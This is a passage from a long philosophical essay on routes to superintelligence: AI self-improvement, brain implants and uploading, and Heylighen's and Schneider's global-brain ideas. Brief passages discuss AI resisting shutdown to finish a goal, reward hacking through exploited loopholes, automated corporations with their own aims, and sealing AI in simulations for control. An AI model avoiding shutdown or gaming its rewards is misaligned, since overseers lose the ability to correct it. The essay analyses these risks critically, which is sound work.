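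Still, the case for growth faster than exponential has strengthened since Thorstad asked for strong evidence of it. There is now a measured acceleration, and AI is probably at least partly responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It seems more likely than not that *p* is currently above 1 if you count the computing power that companies add in response to better AI. It is much less clear whether *p* would stay above 1 with the hardware held fixed. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies here, because one stretch of a curve is little evidence of how the curve behaves several orders of magnitude further up.

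### Succession

No machine yet improves itself without people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The self-improving system is currently a whole company, including its staff, models and data centres. Veitas and Weinbaum could fairly cite this as an example of their loop between tools and intelligence.

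Self-improving machines lead beyond the human only if their improvement stops depending on people. By Lifland and colleagues' test, that point is close when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI. People might still contribute then, but the work could go on without them.

On this route, machines overtake humans, who do not themselves become posthuman. Chalmers allows that people with enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion, but biological tissue is slow, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think. He therefore suspects any enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage", before people either abandon that core or design wholly new systems.

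The machines would be our descendants in a loose sense. People built their predecessors and wrote most of the text today's models learn from, so some human knowledge and habits of thought might last a long time in them. But this would not keep any particular person alive. Unless the machines or their makers did more for the people left behind, such as copying their minds, humans would live alongside the machines for as long as the machines allowed it.

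## Humans who merge with machines

Self-improving machines would overtake people. Supporters of intelligence amplification hope that raising human intelligence would let people keep up. In *The Merge*, Vance writes that Silicon Valley uses the title phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

People could merge with machines in stages, starting with aids outside the body, then brain implants, genetic changes, artificial replacements for parts of the brain, and finally uploading, which means copying a whole mind into a computer. People already use external aids, but nobody can yet upload a mind, even that of a fly.

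### Kurzweil's version

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil now defines the singularity as the merger of humans and machines. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of each mind would by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 minds would have grown "many millions-fold". In his account, AI would extend people rather than compete with them.

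Kurzweil's case rests partly on speed. Neurons run at several hundred cycles a second and computer chips at several billion, roughly ten million times as fast. He also expects extra layers of neocortex to allow kinds of thought that people can't now imagine. Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes* compares this to the growth of the neocortex about two million years ago, which in his view made our ancestors human. But that growth happened over many generations, and each child's brain wired itself up with the larger cortex already in place. An adult would have to learn to think with extra layers that were absent while the brain developed.

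### Aids outside the body

A phone already stores the driving directions that its owner would otherwise have to remember, as Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) points out. Some philosophers would count the phone as part of the owner's mind. In their 1998 argument for the extended mind thesis, Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed that if a man with memory loss relies on a notebook just as other people rely on their memories, the notebook is part of his mind too.

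*Artificial intelligence, extended cognition, and the narratives of cyberimmortality* describes how people use the extended cognition thesis to make digital immortality sound plausible. They reason that if a mind already reaches beyond the body, it might be able to do without the body. This doesn't follow, because a notebook is part of a man's mind only while he is there to use it. The article also draws on Daniel Susser's argument that a body is fundamental to every aspect of intelligent life. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a brain model alone would be enough, though a simulated or robotic body might meet the objection.

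External aids need no surgery, and they improve whenever AI does. But users can exchange information with them only through the eyes, ears, mouth and fingers. Brain implants are supposed to remove this limit.

### Implants that read and write

The best evidence on long-term use of brain–computer interfaces comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software turns the recorded brain activity into the sounds of English and then into the most likely words. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute.

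When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right. In daily use he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct. He needs helpers to spend about 20 minutes a day connecting the wires that pass through his skin.

This is a wonderful result for someone who can barely speak, but ordinary conversation is faster, at around 150 words a minute. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so 56 words a minute is only five or six bits a second. His brain-controlled cursor reaches 2.9 bits a second, while Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. Other implants are similarly limited. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes one that reads attempted finger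 movements on an imaginary keyboard, with a top speed of 22 words a minute.

*Think Fast*, a document from the manufacturer Paradromics, gives a far higher figure for one device, over 200 bits a second. But this is a benchmark of the device, and no patient has communicated at that rate. A faster connection also wouldn't do much to help a person think of something to say.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device in a patient in January 2024. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that only 10 to 15% of that patient's electrodes were working. The company has since implanted devices in more than 30 people. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 American regulators let the company begin testing the experimental implant in the kind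 of large trial that normally comes before a request for approval.

All these systems read the commands that the brain would normally send to muscles. Kurzweil's merger would also require computers to write thoughts into the brain, not just simple signals. Some implants stimulate the brain, for example to control tremors or restore a sense. But *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, notes that speech implants still work in only one direction.

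The timetable also looks too short. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the amount of brain data researchers can record at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, which means it has doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, going from 256 electrodes to a million would take 12 doublings, or about 30 years, and there would still be only one electrode for every 86,000 neurons. AI might speed up the engineering, but researchers would still have to test each device in people and wait to see whether it lasts. Much of the past growth also came from using optical methods on animals, and those methods would be hard to use in humans.

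### Pearce and the self-editing human

David Pearce, a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, thinks biological humans could drive the intelligence explosion. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he describes people using AI to rewrite their own genes. Editing embryos would be slow because each round takes a human generation, and he expects the gains to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Editing the genes of living adults would be faster, since someone made smarter by one edit could design the next one better. Pearce expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis" rather than simple replacement.

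Chalmers's example, in which 49 rounds of 10% improvement compound to a hundredfold gain, allows a rough comparison of speeds. At one round per 25-year generation, the gain would take about 1,200 years, which fits Pearce's estimate. If adults could edit themselves every five years, it would take about 245 years. Machines with improvement cycles of months would reach it much sooner.

Single genetic edits can also have unwanted side effects. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person could add a second edit to dull the pain, but admits that the complications would soon multiply.

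Pearce also admits that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably refuse most of them, so he expects amateur "biohackers" to go ahead without them. This would save time but damage the feedback loop, because a person who makes twenty edits and then feels cleverer doesn't know which of them helped, or whether any did. Pearce hopes that computer models will predict the effects. But if models become good enough to do this for a whole brain, machines will be doing the hardest part of the work.

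Medicine is still far from using gene editing to raise an adult's intelligence. In late 2023 regulators approved the first treatment that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. Doctors take out blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back, which they can't do with neurons. Intelligence also depends on many genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and an adult brain has already done most of its growing.

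Pearce also favors biology for another reason: he thinks that digital computers have no experiences, and that an unconscious machine could never fully match what consciousness does. Kurzweil sees biology as the handicap. He argues, according to Faruque's *Immortality through AI?* (2026), that protein works only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, so even a genetically engineered superhuman would be inferior to an advanced robot.

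Even if Pearce is right that computers feel nothing, he could still be wrong about whether humans or machines will get ahead. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research without anyone having settled whether they are conscious. His view would matter more for judging whether a world run by such machines would be worth having.

### Replacing and copying the brain

Artificial parts could also replace brain tissue. Kurzweil expects tiny medical robots to repair the body from inside, and people to rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s. A replacement part would have to respond to the surrounding tissue as the original did, and keep learning as the original would have. Cochlear implants do part of the inner ear's job, but no device can yet replace a piece of the cortex.

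Uploading would require scientists to map a brain's wiring, find out how its cells behave, and run a model of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an *emulation*, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if you asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report having no memory of it.

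Their survey, with approximate total neuron counts added, shows how far the work has got:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
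| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About a million | Small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% | Tiny samples in patients | Simplified tests of computer capacity |

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images alone would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

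A complete map would not be enough either. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly, and nobody knows which other details matter. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits could all turn out to be necessary.

People can easily mistake a simulation for an upload, as work on the fruit fly shows. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons that made a simulated body walk and groom itself. The model can't form memories because its connections never change (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). A newer map of a male fly's nervous system covers about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026), and enthusiasts soon used it to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded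 that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

Lifelike movement is very little proof that a model reproduces a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how a team at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained a separate neural network to translate between them. The result walked much like a fly. A human upload could mislead in a similar way, since a model that talked just like your grandmother might have learned to do so without reproducing much of her brain.

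### Would the biological part drop out?

Even if the technology worked, the biological part of a merged mind might only slow it down. Suppose a decision takes the neurons half a second and the artificial part a thousandth of a second. If the artificial part has to wait for the neurons, the decision takes 0.501 seconds, and making the artificial part a million times faster hardly helps. A mind without neurons could decide about 500 times faster. Something similar happened in chess, where teams of a person and a computer could beat computers alone for some years, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

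Kurzweil replies that the AIs will be part of us, so we will be doing whatever they do. This credits us with the AIs' work, but it doesn't make our neurons any faster. If the neurons contribute less than a thousandth of the thinking, someone who removes them loses very little ability and gains a lot of speed.

A better reply is that the slow, biological part could set the goals. The human cortex does far more elaborate thinking than the older parts of the brain that produce hunger and fear, yet people spend much of their intelligence on getting food and avoiding danger. A chief executive can also direct a company without working as fast as the whole of it. The biological part might likewise direct a much larger mind by making only occasional decisions.

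Merging with machines could work, but only if the artificial part reliably pursued what the biological part wanted. Engineers would face much the same problem with an implant as with a separate machine. The competitive pressure Vinge described would make this problem worse, because it would favour minds that relied less and less on their neurons.

Unless progress in AI stops or slows sharply, machines will probably surpass people before people can merge with them. AI is already speeding up AI research, while brain implants are only now entering large trials and still carry less information than a computer mouse. Amplifying human intelligence would then depend on technology that those machines had developed, and on whether they or their owners were willing to share it.

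### Would the same person survive?

Kurzweil asks whether a copy made by scanning a person's brain would be the same person. He thinks of the self as a pattern of information. Faruque writes that, on this view, people would move their "mind files" between computers, as they now move documents, and avoid death by making regular backups.

Scanning that leaves the original unharmed is a problem for this view. You walk out of the clinic, and a copy with all your memories wakes up in a computer. The two of you then have different experiences. If a doctor offered to kill you painlessly because the copy was doing well, you would have good reason to refuse. So having the same pattern doesn't seem to be enough to make the copy you. If the scan had destroyed your brain, the copy would be just the same, and the only difference would be that the original no longer existed.

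Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload. In his example, doctors replace 1% of a person's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After 100 months, or a little over eight years, no biological brain remains. The person never falls silent or notices a change, and it seems odd to say that they died in any particular month.

But the difference between the methods is less clear than it looks. If replacing a brain over eight years is safe, is it still safe over eight days, or eight seconds? The same circuits replace the same tissue, only faster, and at the limit the process looks just like destroying a brain and switching on a copy. Doctors could also keep the tissue they removed and reassemble it, which would again leave two candidates for being the original person. So either gradual replacement is less safe than it seems, or copying is less bad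 than it seems.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people should care about whether somebody in the future has their memories, character and intentions, caused in the right way, rather than about whether that person is them. This continuity can exist even if the question of identity has no answer. Someone who agrees with Parfit can accept copying, but his view will not much reassure anyone who wants to go on experiencing things personally. No experiment could show whether the original person had survived, because a copy would sincerely report having survived either way.

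Present methods lead only towards copying, the kind of uploading with the weakest claim to preserve the person. Mapping a brain in enough detail means fixing it chemically after death and cutting it into very thin slices. Gradual replacement would need working substitutes for living brain tissue, which don't exist.

Enhancement raises a further problem, even for people who accept the pattern view. Unlike a backup, which preserves a pattern, a millionfold expansion would add far more to the pattern than was there before. Kurzweil could reply that a child survives growing into a very different adult. That's fair, but most people would probably be less sure that an adult survives becoming a millionth part of something else.

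### Žižek and the wired brain

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek objects to linking brains directly to one another, even if everyone involved survives. Philosophy Portal's *Technological Singularity as Idea* summarises his argument from *Hegel in a Wired Brain*. People now reach each other only through language, which never quite captures what they mean or want. Žižek thinks this gap causes desire and is part of what makes someone a self. A direct link is supposed to close the gap by cutting out language, so he sees immersion in a shared mind as a kind of apocalypse. Kurzweil looks forward to much the same thing, and hopes for art that puts a character's raw, nonverbal thoughts straight into our brains.

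Both may overestimate how direct a link could be. No two brains are wired alike, so the activity that goes with the thought of a dog in one would mean nothing in another. Software would have to learn each brain's patterns and translate between them through a common code. That code would function much like a language and, like a language, would leave things out.

Existing implants don't threaten the gap either. The man with ALS sends words, he decides when to try to speak, and a privacy mode stops the system from recording what he says. Žižek's objection applies more strongly to a link that its users couldn't filter or switch off. If another person's wishes entered your mind with nothing to mark them as someone else's, you might no longer be able to tell which wishes were your own.

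## A global network of people and machines

On the third route, the whole network of people, computers and the links between them becomes superintelligent, rather than any single machine or enhanced person. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has argued that superhuman intelligence can arise only in this way.

### The brain in the vat

Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to AI far more intelligent than humans. As a precaution, he suggested creating AI inside a simulated world it could not leave. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen replied that intelligence could not arise in such a closed system.

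Heylighen sees intelligence as continuous adaptation to the world through a body. Somebody carrying a full cup of coffee across a room uses eyes, fingers and balance to notice mistakes at once and keep correcting the cup's angle, without needing a theory of how liquids move. A program without senses or muscles gets no such feedback.

An intelligent agent also needs values, or it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Heylighen thinks these come from evolution and experience. His example, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is an animal that spits out a bitter berry. The taste makes the animal reject the berry before it can do harm, and this aversion evolved because animals that liked poisonous berries would have died.

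He also argued that a sealed program that keeps rewriting itself will run out of changes to make. At best it would become a sophisticated expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge within a limited field.

### Does self-improvement have to run down?

This last argument relies on a piece of mathematics. If you take the square root of 100, then the square root of the result, and so on, you get

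100, 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15, 1.07, …

The numbers approach 1, and since the square root of 1 is 1, they would stay there. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of the function. If you start at 0.01 instead, the numbers rise towards 1. Heylighen thinks a program whose only input is its own output will also settle at some final version of itself.

Other functions behave differently, though, even when they take in nothing from outside:

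| Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.04 | Settles at 1 |
| 3 − x | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Loops forever |
| 1.1x | 2 | 2.2 | 2.42 | 2.66 | 2.93 | Grows without limit |
| x² | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | Grows ever faster |

Squaring also has a fixed point at 1, so having a fixed point isn't enough; the steps also have to lead towards it. From 1.1, a square root takes you to about 1.05, which roughly halves the distance to 1, while squaring takes you to 1.21, which roughly doubles it.

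So Heylighen assumes in this example what he needs to show. Chalmers's machines, each 10% more intelligent than the last, follow the third rule in the table. To prove that they would follow the first rule instead, he would have to show that each improvement makes the next one smaller. That is the argument about diminishing returns again, and it does not depend on whether the machine is sealed or has a body.

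There are two better versions of the argument. One starts from the fact that any real computer has a finite memory. If it gets no input and does nothing at random, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The improvement therefore has to stop at some point, but it could go very far first.

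The other version is about information. A sealed machine can't work out how many people live in Lisbon, or whether a new drug damages the liver, just by thinking. I think this is the part of Heylighen's argument most worth keeping, but a lack of outside information limits what the machine can know about the world more than how well it can think. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon started with random moves and came close to the best human players by playing backgammon against itself more than a million times. The only feedback it needed was who had won, which the rules of the game determined.

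### Theorems from systems without bodies

An unreleased OpenAI model has since put Heylighen's claim about expert systems to a severe test. In December 2026 it disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A computer check in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, confirmed the main result.

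Two months earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

Traditional expert systems apply rules that their programmers got from specialists, but no specialist knew these proofs. No human or machine can have learned about exotic four-dimensional spheres by handling them, either. The claim that a program without a body could never be more than an expert system is therefore false.

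Heylighen could answer that mathematics is the easiest case for a mind in a vat, because checking a proof doesn't require looking at the world, while biology still requires experiments. He could add that present systems aren't fully cut off from the world, since they run programs, read the error messages and search the web. Both points are fair, but accepting them means giving up the claim that intelligence needs a body. They suggest that an intelligent system needs some way to find out when it is wrong, which a proof checker can provide as well as a body can.

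The same results fit another part of his view much better. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including centuries of mathematics. Stock and Stock (2023), in *Large Language Models*, describe such systems as conduits through which collective intelligence flows to individuals. On this reading, the proofs are a recent product of a network that includes everyone whose mathematics the models learned from.

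That seems right as an account of where the ability came from, but it doesn't follow that the ability still depends on the network. A mathematician who learned everything from other people can still prove a theorem alone. Likewise, a trained model can run in one company's data centre without the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Heylighen's argument depends on superhuman intelligence existing only in distributed form, which is a much stronger claim than saying it learned from many people.

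Heylighen's own position has changed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* credits language models with "remarkable intelligence" and explains how they absorb human values as well as knowledge from text. In his view, though, they have no goals of their own. Everything an organism wants grows out of its need to stay alive, whereas a language model takes its goals from the requests of the people it answers. He concludes that it has no motive to dominate or eliminate anyone.

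Heylighen also thinks that a machine with great intelligence and one crude goal is impossible, because realistic choices involve too many interacting considerations to calculate. Just 24 considerations, each of which could go well or badly, would produce 16.8 million combinations. But chess programs don't examine every possible game, and they still beat every human player. A machine that pursued a bad goal using rough estimates could also do a lot of harm. It wouldn't need an urge to survive, because an unfinished goal would give it a reason to avoid being stopped. Heylighen himself describes how programs trained by reward exploit loopholes that their designers never intended.

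### From social organism to global brain

The idea of the global brain is much older than the Internet. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) traces the comparison between society and a living body back to Aristotle. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the comparison in detail but thought it failed for consciousness, which is concentrated in one small part of an animal but spread among all the members of a society. In 1935 the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet imagined people reading the world's knowledge on individual screens from their armchairs, and H. G. Wells soon proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that he hoped would bring peace. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw a layer of shared thought, the noosphere, forming around the planet. In 1977 Turchin predicted a metasystem transition in which people would link their nervous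 systems directly into a "superbeing". The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982.

Heylighen's *The Global Brain* proposes a mechanism for the metaphor, in which people and devices are agents joined by links of different strengths. Problems, questions and opportunities travel along these links, and a link gets stronger whenever an agent benefits from what came along it.

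Suppose you have two acquaintances who know about plumbing. Your link to each starts at strength 1 and gains 1 for every problem that person solves. You ask each of them ten questions, and one solves eight and the other two. The links now have strengths of 9 and 3, so if you choose between them in proportion to strength, the better plumber gets three-quarters of your future questions. If billions of people did the same, problems would tend to reach whoever can solve them without anyone having to organise it. In the 1990s Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms to do something similar for the web, turning sequences of pages that readers often followed into direct links.

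The rule's weak point is how it defines a benefit. It strengthens whatever agents find rewarding, which may be a correct answer or a satisfying rumour, so a network that learned this way could become very good at giving people what they click on.

Cooperation is another difficulty. Biologists think separate organisms rarely merge into larger ones because free riders exploit those who contribute, and Heylighen accepted in 2011 that humanity was not yet a superorganism. He hopes the web reduces the problem, because knowledge isn't used up when shared, and contributors to something like Wikipedia may gain a reputation or corrections to their work. This explains Wikipedia well, but it doesn't extend to things that can run out or that somebody has to pay for. Better communication doesn't change the fact that a country burning cheap coal gets the benefit while everyone shares the damage.

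### Almost divine powers

In *Return to Eden?*, published in a 2014 collection, Heylighen describes what the network might do once it works well. Its abilities would so far exceed ours that he describes them using what he calls a pragmatic version of the traditional attributes of God. The definitions below come from the paper's abstract, reproduced in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), and the means come from a HuffPost summary (2014).

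| Power | What it means here | Some of the expected means |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve our problems | AI, online courses, a web that computers can interpret |
| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Wearable computers, connected objects, cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, 3D printing, nanotechnology |
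| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness of the greatest number | Education, abundance, closer contact between people |

Heylighen expected all this within a few decades. He also warned of failures that cascade through a tightly connected system, ideas that spread like parasites and make people lose touch with reality, abilities that decline when people live passively, and a backlash against rapid change. He proposed a "global immune system" to deal with the worst of these.

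Some of the powers could arrive without the others. For example, knowledge could become nearly free while houses and surgery stayed expensive. The last power is the hardest to defend. Even HuffPost's enthusiastic summary describes it that way, and bases its case on the observation that richer, better educated and better connected people tend to be less violent. Even if that is true of people, it would be little evidence about a network in which machines made most of the decisions.

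*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a commentary in the same collection, praised Heylighen for making a benevolent global brain plausible but found no strong argument that it was *likely*. It argued that individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before the network had time to flourish. That objection looks stronger now. A few companies own the strongest systems and keep some of them for internal use, whereas Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to appear in a very different way.

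### Two million agents and very little conversation

Heylighen's mechanism works only if useful coordination grows out of ordinary interaction. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such coordination on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They counted a group as collectively intelligent if it did better than its best member working alone.

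The researchers planted agents that behaved like ordinary users but posted test problems. Some problems were very hard academic questions, others required members to combine information scattered across several comments, and the easiest required little more than counting in turn. The society did far worse on the hard questions than a single leading model, rarely combined the scattered information, and often failed even at the counting.

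Most of the posts got no reply, and two million agents that don't interact are no more capable than one. When agents did take part, they often combined the information correctly, so the problem was low participation.

MoltBook is not a fair test of the whole idea, because its agents had no shared task and little to gain from helping, whereas the links Heylighen describes strengthen because somebody benefits. But the experiment counts against the hope that a global mind will appear once enough agents are online. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, likewise attributes what a group can do to how its members are connected, what each contributes and how information moves between them. Somebody usually has to arrange these things, so a company is a more promising model for a superhuman network than a crowd is.

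### Schneider's less cheerful version

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that companies are already building such networks. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, based on lectures in Lisbon, sets out the argument in steps:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", meaning that it either surpasses people at everything or, like a savant, far surpasses them at some things while remaining poor at others.
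2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain, with a worldwide and integrated presence on the Internet, working through the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "d-nodes" (dynamical nodes) of that system, which means that they both send it information and respond to what it sends back.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first and third steps are already true, because chatbots are savants and anyone who uses social media is a d-node, even without an implant. She isn't sure whether the second is true yet, partly because governments may run systems that outsiders know nothing about, but she expects it to be true within five to ten years.

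The argument proves less than its conclusion suggests, because "part of" can mean very little. A dog and its owner respond to each other all day, and you could call them parts of one household, but the dog isn't part of the owner's mind. Schneider doesn't claim that d-nodes share a mind with the network. Her definition also covers two very different things, a global brain that forms its own goals and a "leashed" one that an organisation controls. The leashed kind might be little more than Google with better AI, and it would be its owners' tool rather than a successor to humanity.

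Her more original worry is what she calls the megasystem control problem. Each company tests its own AI, but nobody is responsible for what happens when thousands of systems from rival companies interact. She compares testing each system alone to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. Users also cannot tell where such a network begins and ends, since one app may pass data to several others.

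The MoltBook results make it seem less likely that these systems will combine into a superior mind by accident. But automated systems can do damage without forming such a mind, as they did in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another.

### Is the superintelligence already here?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks people have lived with superintelligence for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk at Harvard, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that no individual can. He hopes that people, machines and the environment will become a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence", in the words of the Berkman Klein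 Center's announcement of the talk (2025).

One of Weyl's examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement in factories. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about making a car, so they taught the most useful facts about the wider process. Workers who knew how their own step fitted in were better at improving it, which made the whole network more capable.

He is right that a company can be superhuman in what it produces, since nobody can build an airliner alone. But Vinge used the word differently, for a mind that would have thoughts ours can't reach. An organisation still depends on some member, or now some machine, having the crucial insight. If existing institutions count as superintelligent, the singularity either already happened in ancient Sumer or has nothing to do with superintelligence, and we can't tell from either conclusion whether something new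 is coming.

Weyl also makes the practical claim that separating AI from people makes it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable, and useless, because it has no place in how people produce things. The recent proofs count against the claim that it would be useless. It could still be dangerous, and a system that is useful without people is arguably more dangerous than one that isn't.

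### What becomes of the individual

In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen argued that a more integrated society would give its members more freedom and room to differ. Comparing people to cells nonetheless makes many readers think of totalitarian states, where the individual exists to serve the whole. Heylighen's argument has some merit, since a person with an unusual interest is much better off in a connected world than in a village.

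Schneider writes that any new level of organisation brings "dissolvence", a term from the study of complex systems. When parts combine into a whole that can do new things, they lose some of the abilities they had separately. A liver cell, for example, can't leave the body to find food. People accept a similar trade-off when they live under laws, and they usually gain from it, but the terms can get worse without anyone noticing. Teilhard, who welcomed the process, wrote that people were daily becoming less able to think or act on their own.

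Heylighen's own answer to free riders makes the problem more serious. Working with the psychologist Donald Campbell, he proposed that closely connected groups discipline free riders through pressure to conform, because a free rider is usually a minority of one. Someone with a new idea is usually a minority of one too, so pressure strong enough to stop free riders will also bear on people with new ideas. It is hard to see how members of the network could tell the two apart in advance.

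The interests of the whole can also differ from those of its members. Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, present the Covid pandemic as evidence of how resilient and intelligent the global system is. Scientists developed vaccines in record time, and there was no famine or lasting economic collapse. They conclude that the pandemic "passed without major disasters", just after mentioning that it killed millions of people. This is reasonable as a description of a superorganism, since a body can lose many cells and be fine, but it is an odd standard from the point of view of the individual people who make up the system.

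Ronfeldt challenges Heylighen's hope for one global superorganism, arguing in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* that separate, competing superorganisms have become more likely to exist far into the future. A person might then belong to an American or a Chinese network, each with reasons to demand loyalty.

The network might also stop needing people. *From AGI to ASI* describes how many AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with aims that differ from those of any member. Such a corporation would be a superhuman network in Heylighen's sense, but without humans. If people slow a network down, competition could push them out of it, just as it could push neurons out of a merged mind.

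The best reply, found in Heylighen's recent work, is that if machines have no goals of their own, people are the system's only source of purpose. This would give individuals a lasting role even if they did almost none of the thinking. But d-nodes receive information as well as send it. Schneider describes how social media companies hold people's attention with a stream of emotional material that strengthens what they already believe, and she expects chatbots that know each user well to be even more persuasive. People become less able to steer the network as it shapes more of what they want.

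## When descendants stop being human

Each of the three routes could produce successors to present-day people, but it isn't obvious which successors would no longer be human. A woman with a cochlear implant is plainly still human, but an uploaded copy of her, much altered after two centuries, might not be. Philosophers who try to distinguish humans from their nonhuman successors have mostly considered either what a being can do or what group it belongs to.

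### Bostrom's test

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, looks at what it can do. He calls a being posthuman if it has at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive
- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention, but also the ability to appreciate things like music and humour
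- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people

A person needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. Bostrom imagines someone who celebrates a 170th birthday in perfect health, talks with friends in a language more expressive than English, and plays games no present human could follow. But someone as fit at 170 as at 30, with an ordinary mind and ordinary tastes, would also qualify.

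That person might still have a passport, a mortgage and grandchildren, and everyone would think of them as a very old human. If the treatment became routine, the whole population could become posthuman in Bostrom's sense without noticing. So the test identifies beings with remarkable abilities, but we can't use it to determine whether they have stopped being human.

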